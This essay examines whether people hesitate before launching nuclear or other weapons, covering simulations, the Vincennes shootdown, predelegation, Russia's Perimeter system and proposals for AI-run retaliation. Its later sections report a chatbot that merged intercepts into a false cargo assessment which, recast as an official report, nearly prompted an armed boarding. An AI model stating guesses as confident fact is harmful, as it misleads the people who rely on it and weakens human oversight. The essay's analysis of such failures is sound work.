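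Some of the incidents missing from the record would make the past look safer, and others would make it look more dangerous. An officer who dismisses an impossible reading in five seconds and goes back to work may leave no record. Nobody makes a note either when an officer believes a false alarm and a colleague corrects him a moment later. Without these cases, nobody can calculate how often hesitation fails.

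### Do people in general hold back?

In a wargame or an experiment, researchers can observe both the people who choose to launch and those who don't. During the Cold War, senior American officials played many wargames that included a possible nuclear war. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the declassified records to study whether players would use nuclear weapons in different scenarios and how they explained their choices. According to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, he studied officials because the public does not make these decisions. Players held back partly to avoid nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

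Those are good reasons not to start a nuclear war. They carry less weight when the screens show that the other side has fired, because a president can no longer avoid provoking an attack that seems to be under way. Pauly's evidence therefore supports restraint about first use more than restraint after a warning.

Even in war games, restraint depended on who was playing and how. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the first political-military simulations, which two divisions of RAND developed in the 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint.

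Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built the closest test of a decision after a warning. In their virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, the participant is the American president. Borger (2021) tried it for The Guardian and described it in *‘15 minutes to save the world’*. A siren sounded, an officer led him to an underground room, and a voice reported that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at the American silos. About two million Americans would die. A clock showed that he had less than thirteen minutes, and a general told him that the United States would lose its entire land-based missile force if he didn't decide in time.

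His aide laid out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited counterforce | missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale counterforce | a wider range of nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Largest strike | also the leadership and war industries | 30–45 million |

Borger asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, and his advisers said it was impossible to know. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike that would go ahead only after missiles had landed and somebody had confirmed the attack. Because he might be dead by then, his advisers suggested that he delegate launch authority to the vice president, so his hesitation depended on a form of predelegation.

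Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". In a later podcast, which Riles summarised in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Weiner gave a lower figure, saying that two-thirds of participants launched, even after hearing that the alarm might be false. The figures may differ because they cover different groups of participants, or because of how the researchers counted people who, like Borger, postponed the strike.

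Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project, describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations. Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington took part between September and December 2021. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) includes transcripts of what they did and of the interviews afterwards. An earlier showing at the Munich Security Conference in 2020 drew more than 100 officials, diplomats and security experts. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist and colleague of Weiner's, told The New European that the vast majority of them launched and that many did so within five minutes, though they had fifteen and gained nothing by launching early.

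These results are the best evidence that hesitation under a deadline is far from automatic, but they have limits. The simulation ends without revealing whether the attack was real, so nobody can count how many launches were mistakes. Weiner suspected that some people chose an option just to make the experience stop, which a real president might do too. The general's warning was also too strong, since Montoya and Kemp estimate that at least a quarter of the silo missiles would survive. A president who knew that might have felt freer to wait.

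The list of options also affects the decision. In a separate survey experiment by Weiner, people chose to launch less often when the list included not launching, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Many of those who switched to not launching would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner inferred that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought to ask for an option they were not offered. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, recommends printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes.

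Surveys of the American public show that adding an option can also make people less restrained. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people about a war in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48% approved of one that would kill two million.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) put versions of this scenario to 2,957 Americans. They told everyone that the United States would win the ground war without a nuclear strike, but varied how many American troops would die doing so. They initially offered each person only one size of strike. When they did not mention troop deaths, 13.8% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war. When they said 40,000 American troops would die, 50% did.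 Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

Later in the survey, everyone could choose either of the two strikes or the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. In this group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One wrote that 100,000 deaths seemed "kind of like a bargain" compared with two million. Among those who had first seen the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changed total support for using a nuclear weapon.

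The survey measures willingness to use nuclear weapons first, with no time pressure and no false alarm to detect, so it can't show how often people would doubt a warning. About 70% of choices were for the ground war, but a sizeable minority of people needed little provocation to choose nuclear weapons, and many people changed their minds when the researchers changed the list.

Public attitudes can also influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It is uncertain how far any of these findings would hold in a real crisis, and there is little research. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026),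 in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 relevant articles published since the end of the Cold War, many of them scattered one-off studies.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The missiles were conventional, but nobody could call them back, and a person had to approve the launch. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American military's investigation, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings and found that the sensors had tracked the aircraft correctly.

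The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. That morning the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its forward gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to aim its rear gun that loose objects flew across the control room.

The airliner took off at 10:17 Iranian time from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. It was 27 minutes late and flying its usual route to Dubai, which took it towards the Vincennes. Its transponder was sending a civilian code, but an operator on the ship also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield. Another sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it.

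Once the crew had begun to think the aircraft was an F-14, several of them reported that it was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker would. One report put it at 7,800 feet and about 450 knots. The recordings show it above 12,000 feet and still climbing, at about 380 knots. The large displays in front of the captain, Will Rogers, did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller screen and compare two readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

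Rogers did hesitate. He told his superior in Bahrain that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed but told him to warn it first. Rogers let it come to roughly half that distance. The crew sent ten warnings, but seven went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. An officer called out that the aircraft might be civilian, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. He gave the order to fire less than four minutes after he first learned of the possible threat, and the missiles hit at 10:24.

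Rogers's delay gave the crew time to catch the mistake, but every new report came from people who already believed they were watching a fighter. Unlike the officers in Omaha in June 1980, he had no independent source to check. The crew might have caught the mistake if a second person had read the altitude twice, half a minute apart.

David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing and correctly decided that it was no threat. He was astonished to hear that the Vincennes was going to fire, but he reasoned that a ship with Aegis and its own intelligence team must know something he didn't, and he did not object in time.

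Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but not fired at it. The navy removed the captain, and revised rules made clear to commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

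## Why did the Soviet Union automate retaliation, and why were people kept in it?

While a captain who waits too long may lose the ship, a government may lose everyone who can order retaliation. Under assertive control, only the leadership can launch the missiles, so those that survived would then stay in their silos. Hesitation adds to the danger, since a leader who spends ten minutes doubting a warning may be killed before ordering retaliation.

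Some leaders have dealt with this problem by leaving orders for subordinates who may outlive them. The Soviet Union also built an automated retaliation system that detects a nuclear attack and, without the national leadership, sends launch orders or passes on launch authority.

### Orders left behind

President Eisenhower began predelegation in the mid-1950s with the nuclear weapons meant to shoot down Soviet bombers over American territory. Feaver and Geers consider defensive weapons the easiest case because they are useful only for a short time and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada. According to the National Security Archive, presidents were willing to make the defensive use of nuclear weapons almost automatic.

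On 22 May 1957, Eisenhower approved a general authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions that followed. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without the president's approval if there was a major attack and they could not reach him or had no time to. Major attacks included missiles from a submarine, an assault on large American forces abroad, whether nuclear or not, and a nuclear strike on the United States. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

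The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* let the head of Strategic Air Command respond to an attack on the United States only if procedures approved by the president confirmed that a nuclear attack had actually occurred and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. What the commander could do next is still classified. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, which gave parallel orders, required that commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. An early draft, The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited any strike to the necessary weapons and military targets.

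Eisenhower reworked the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said leaving the decision to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The arrangement depended on those commanders waiting until the conditions were met. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He would have been striking first, on his own judgement, while the president was alive and within reach. Feaver and Geers conclude that the risks of predelegation are tolerable only if commanders have complete integrity.

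Orders written in advance can also contain mistakes that nobody can correct in time. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers reviewed Furtherance, a plan for use if the president was dead or missing. The plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The advisers recommended letting commanders retaliate against only the country that had attacked, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Without those changes, a commander who followed the plan could have destroyed a country that had not attacked.

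Britain's version is the letter of last resort. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and the letters stay in a safe on board. A commander may open the letter only after a series of checks indicates that an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and the chosen deputy. By most accounts, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

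The letter lets a prime minister hesitate in advance, without time pressure, but the prime minister has to decide without knowing who attacked, why, or what is left to defend. The choice could depend heavily on who made it. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said he would have retaliated if deterrence had failed. Denis Healey, who as defence secretary in the 1960s might have had to decide in the prime minister's place, said he would have found it very difficult to agree to it. British deterrence relies partly on enemies not knowing whether the letter's writer would choose to retaliate.

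### How Perimeter worked

Soviet officials had their own reasons to worry that their leaders would die before making a decision. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor, based on interviews with former Soviet officials. Nearly all the officials had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. Their accounts of Leonid Brezhnev also suggest that he could hardly have made a decision in ten minutes. During a 1972 exercise, he trembled when asked to push a button and checked with his defence minister that it was "definitely an exercise". After a massive stroke in January 1976, he did very little.

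Engineers devised the retaliation system, Perimeter, during that decade. Many people call it the Dead Hand. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explained that the first missile had sent the order to fire the second. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

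Perimeter cannot launch anything in peacetime and must first be switched on. According to Blair, the General Staff does this in a crisis by sending a coded message, which contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, from its war room in Moscow to a radio bunker about 40 miles to the south. Podvig ties this step to the preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order and needs the political leadership's approval. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff carry the briefcases that transmit this approval. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), codes must arrive from at least two of them. Two of the three would therefore have to refuse to keep the system off.

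Once Perimeter is on, its sensors check for nuclear explosions by measuring light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. Other equipment tests the communication lines to the leadership and the General Staff. If the lines still work, the people at the other end can decide whether to retaliate, and the system does nothing.

A few duty officers decide whether to launch. According to an account posted by Daily Kos (2009), three or four of them sit in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow with a checklist of three questions: whether the system is switched on, whether all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders has stopped, and whether there is seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If the answer to each is yes, they can order the launch.

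The order then goes out by low-frequency radio, through a buried antenna, to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets pass over the missile fields and broadcast orders directly to the missiles, which can fire without any action by their crews. In the 1984 test, a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, launched a large missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The United States had similar rockets, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

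By this stage, the leaders are dead or out of contact and the system bypasses the missile crews, so the officers in the bunker are the only people left who could hesitate.

### How much do the duty officers decide?

Blair thought the people in the system decided very little. He wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. David Hoffman, a Washington Post reporter who later wrote a history of the system, gives them a larger role. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on Hoffman's website, explains that Soviet leaders had a fully automatic system designed, then had second thoughts and built one that left the decision to three surviving duty officers.

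The Soviet Union dropped a version of the system in which computers would have stored the data on the attack and ordered retaliation "without human control", according to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. The case for that version rested partly on the concern that people might hesitate. Soviet commanders feared that human operators might have pangs of conscience, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Hoffman's book.

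West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Colonel Valery Yarynich's superiors assigned him to perfect the retaliation system when it was in trouble. The system, which the newspaper describes as "partially automatic", went on duty in 1985. Yarynich later worked at a General Staff research centre, where his modelling showed that command systems were the most vulnerable part of the nuclear forces.

The officials BDM interviewed disagreed about whether an automatic trigger was ever deployed. General Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said the military had explored one, judged it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work on it. Several others said it was deployed, but that the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

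Podvig cites the best evidence, Soviet documents from the 1980s. They describe a proposal to switch on a fully automatic mode during a period of threat and tell the adversary about it, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The proposal did not win enough support, and the command system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain would still have had to assess the situation before launching. He also says outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers in the reserve command post have.

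These accounts differ less than they seem to. The officials who remembered an automatic trigger for use in crises may have been describing Perimeter as built, which leaders switch on only in a crisis. Blair's small team and Hoffman's duty officers may also be the same people. It remains unclear whether the officers are supposed to exercise judgement or only to confirm that three conditions apply. Even in the second case, an officer who had to press something could decline to, much as an American launch crew could.

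Danilevich cited danger and unreliability, not a general faith in human judgement. Elsewhere in the system, Soviet designers trusted an algorithm over an operator. According to Ryabikhin, they first gave the early warning satellites a visual channel so that an operator could look at the picture, but later removed it. They argued that top specialists had written and tested the decision algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset. Petrov had relied on that kind of picture in 1983. Operators could still argue that a warning was mistaken, but the warning went up the chain automatically.

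The difference may be that several levels of command had a chance to reject a false alarm from a satellite computer, but nobody had that chance after the command rockets took off. Podvig mentions another sign of caution from the original design work on Soviet command and control, when engineers set a target that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target could not cover a launch that the leaders had authorised in advance and that happened because the sensors were wrong.

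Russia has said little about Perimeter since. Ryabikhin reports that General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that the system existed and was on combat duty. The defence ministry's website dates its introduction to 1986, a year later than most accounts. Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed report that its central component uses artificial intelligence, but he considers the system's real capabilities unknown. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading the systems that control Russia's nuclear forces, however advanced those systems already were. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines. None of these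 statements covers what the duty officers are allowed to do.

### Did Perimeter make it easier to wait?

Perimeter arguably made nuclear war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning no longer had to choose between launching at once and risking never launching at all, because he could switch on the system and wait. If the warning was real, the officers in the bunker could retaliate for him. If it was false, there would be no explosions and the communication lines would stay open, so the officers would have no grounds to act.

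A backup system that makes retaliation more certain lets a leader demand stronger evidence before firing. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war by mistake and leaving a real attack unanswered would be equally bad. Let *q* be the chance that waiting through a real attack would destroy the country's ability to respond. Launching early is then the better choice only if the probability that the warning is real exceeds 1/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 80%, that threshold is about 56%. If a backup system reduces *q* to 10%, the threshold rises to about 91%. These values are illustrative, but lowering *q* always raises the threshold.

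Perimeter could provide this benefit as long as Soviet leaders trusted it, even if the United States did not know it existed. But it could not deter an enemy that had never heard of it. An essay in Slate repeated the complaint from the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a secret doomsday machine is "no good for deterrence, only for retaliation by extinction". The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so any good it did during the Cold War came mostly from reassuring Soviet leaders.

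There is little historical evidence that Perimeter reassured the Soviets. Soviet planners had chosen in the late 1960s to wait for explosions before retaliating, well before they had the system. Petrov's alarm came in 1983, two years before Perimeter went on duty, so Perimeter cannot explain the calm that followed. It was in service when the Norwegian rocket appeared in 1995, but there is no sign that anyone switched it on. In its published nuclear doctrine of 2020, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks that sentence may be there mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. Still, having Perimeter has not led Russia to renounce launch on warning.

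Perimeter also created a new danger, because a single event could satisfy both of its main tests. One accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion near Moscow might set off the sensors and cut the lines to the leadership. RAND lists a false sign of attack in Perimeter as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war, along with false early warnings and a conventional conflict near Russia that escalates.

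According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. Three officers underground, cut off from everyone else, would have had much less basis for such restraint. They could not ask Washington what had happened, and they could learn whether other cities were intact only through their instruments. The risk of retaliating for an accident in this way exists only while the system is on. But leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when an accident with a nuclear weapon is more likely and people are readier to see it as an attack.

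The argument for waiting is sound but limited. A leader who trusts Perimeter has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, but it is unknown whether any leader ever waited because of it. Missile submarines also offer the same reassurance without a standing order that a single explosion might trigger.

### An American dead hand?

Some deterrence specialists worry about too much hesitation in nuclear command, although the more common worry is too little. Retaliation cannot bring back the people killed in an attack, so a decent or frightened leader might see no point in it. An enemy who expects that reaction has less reason to fear attacking. On this view, retaliation should depend less on anyone's willingness to order it.

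In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needed its own dead hand, mainly so that it could respond faster. In this line of argument, as *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises it, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike, which might cripple the command system before the president could act, or force a hasty, bad decision. Lowther and McGiffin suggested an AI system that could detect an attack and direct the forces in time, using responses that leaders had chosen in advance.

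The idea has few supporters. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the following month that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before adding AI. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, a former Pentagon official, write that nearly all scholars, including those fairly optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

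Machines fail in ways their designers did not expect. A flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be reversed. A system that learned from data would have hardly any data on nuclear war to learn from. Hackers might also trick such a system into firing, or disable it just before a real attack.

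The proposal also has a more dangerous trigger than Perimeter. Perimeter requires both explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have met neither condition, since nothing had exploded and the command posts stayed in contact throughout. A system designed to respond before fast weapons strike would probably have to act on warning data, which were false in those incidents. It would therefore remove people at the point where they had been most useful.

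In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that governments fearing the sudden loss of their leaders will find automation especially tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer to reduce that temptation by strengthening the forces that would survive an attack. This answers much of the case for automating American retaliation, but only if the command links survive too.

### Are automated threats more believable?

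The case for automation goes beyond surviving a first strike. Strategists have long compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down. The political scientist Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

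Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain and registered their predictions in advance. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

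In the first experiment, people read sentences stating explicitly that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left out those sentences, which weakened the contrast and made the test harder. The third used the milder wording with members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each saw both versions, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
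|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher with automation | higher with automation | about 39% in both versions |
| Support for NATO action despite the threat | lower with automation | lower, but not statistically significant | about 9 points lower with automation |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | more than 13 points higher with automation | higher with automation | no significant difference |

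In the first experiment, 20% strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Even so, 42% to 47% supported defying him, depending on the version. Among the MPs, a nine-point shift is about ten people.

Oddly, the MPs did not think Russia was any more likely to carry out the automated threat, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought an unprecedented machine was a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

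*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also compares these threats with vaguer ones that did not mention nuclear weapons explicitly. Explicit threats, whether automated or under human control, were more believable and more effective than vague ones. Automation also had a disadvantage for the side making the threat. Compared with vague threats, automated ones made the public see Russia as more dangerous and raised support for military spending. They did not have that effect compared with explicit threats under human control.

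Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest", and the scenario favoured the threat because participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the machine existed and was running. A real government would rarely have that assurance, since no state would show an enemy the code. The study also measured what people said about an imaginary crisis, and the MPs were not the ministers who would decide in a real one.

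The experiments provide even less evidence about whether hesitation weakens deterrence of a nuclear attack. In the scenario, Russia was using its threat to keep land it had seized, whereas the purpose of Perimeter was to survive a first strike. The MPs also gave a 39% chance of nuclear use when Putin himself would decide, so they evidently did not think a human decision-maker made the threat empty. Many governments would find much lower odds frightening enough.

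If claims of automation frighten people, leaders may make such claims without building an automatic system. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that in a war over Berlin "our rockets will fire automatically". But according to Podvig, the early Soviet missiles stood on duty without their warheads, which crews would have had to fetch from storage before launch.

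## Do people still hesitate when an AI advises them?

No government has announced that an AI system may launch its nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people must control the decision to use them. But AI can influence a launch, or any other military act, by advising the people who order it. Decision-support software gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. That person can still delay, demand confirmation or refuse. It is less clear whether people do so, especially when the advice comes quickly, reads well and is usually right.

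### What AI does in and around nuclear command

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal launch procedures. He thought AI was "all but certain" to enter the systems around them, such as intelligence analysis, surveillance and conventional weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that by June 2026 AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They mention continuing work on one nuclear use, the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

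Strategic Command's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, is studying how AI could enter nuclear command. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that the institute's team discussed emerging findings with practitioners at Strategic Command's symposium in the summer of 2026. It is not publicly known whether any American warning crew uses AI to judge whether a track on the screen is an attack, and even less is publicly known about Russia and China.

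It is also hard to tell where the nuclear system ends. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Shanahan worries most that officers and presidents may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading.

Leaders can also consult a chatbot themselves. In October 2026, two Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about reports that he had spent hours in the Oval Office the previous December talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The reports don't mention nuclear weapons, but such advice reaches the only person in the American chain of command who can order a launch, and no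 warning officer or military lawyer sees it first.

### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of AI advice nearly causing a military confrontation happened in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The case became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

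The analyst then used AI a second time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.

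Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the boarding. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

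CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources. In the extracts reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources described the boarding party, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Later coverage mostly repeats CNN, sometimes inaccurately. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, for example, credits the analyst with discovering the error, whereas CNN credits officials who examined the analyst's report.

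Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They wanted to know whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter does not confirm the story, because they too relied on press reports.

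The claim about a war is the weakest part. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea during a war would have been much more dangerous, though nobody knows what China would have done.

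### What made the second look possible

The officials had time to check the report. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, so an hour's delay would have done very little harm even if the report had been right about the cargo. A president who hears that missiles are in the air does not have an hour to check. The officials could also have called off the boarding at any point before it began, because aircraft can turn round, as Eisenhower's bombers could.

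They could also check the chatbot's conclusion against its sources, a manifest and some intercepts, which still existed separately from the report. If only the report had survived, rereading it would have shown them the same confident statement in the same official format.

It is less clear that anyone's hesitation caught the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that CNN's story doesn't explain how the error came to light. An official may have had doubts, or a routine review before the operation may have caught it. Otherwise, the boarding party would probably have discovered the mistake when they opened the containers, after the United States had seized a Chinese ship.

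The check also came late. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and the officers who received the report could have asked for its sources before sending up aircraft. CNN found that American agencies use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had launched a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to AI models and to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", some of which were presumably steps at which someone would have asked for a source.

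### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two resulting errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. In a warning centre, automation bias could cause failures on both sides of the always/never tradeoff. A commission error could turn a false alarm into a launch, and an omission error could let an attack go unnoticed, because officers who rely on software to find missiles may not look for the ones it misses.

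One cause is that advice often doesn't state how uncertain it is. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an air force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see what is behind it. An analyst who guesses at a ship's cargo knows it is a guess and may write "possibly". A chatbot can state a guess and a fact in the same tone, and a second program can then put both under an official heading. NORAD's false missile counts of June 1980 also went out in the format of a real warning.

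The other cause is experience. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 200 reports and each report takes ten minutes to check. Someone who checks every report will spend more than 33 hours, on average, to find one error. Supervisors will notice the time spent but not the error, particularly if it was harmless. After a few months a sensible person checks less, which is reasonable until a report contains an error with serious consequences.

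Too much trust in the system weakens the second opinion the human is there to provide. If the system gets one report in 100 wrong and a careful reader catches nine in ten of those mistakes, one mistake gets through per 1,000 reports. If trust has made the reader careless and he catches only one in ten, nine get through, even though there is still a human in the loop.

Keating calls the ship incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. It fits, but nobody has published what the analyst saw on the screen or what they tried to verify. Schneider's remark allows a simpler explanation, that the analyst was careless and would have been even without a chatbot.

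### What the experiments found

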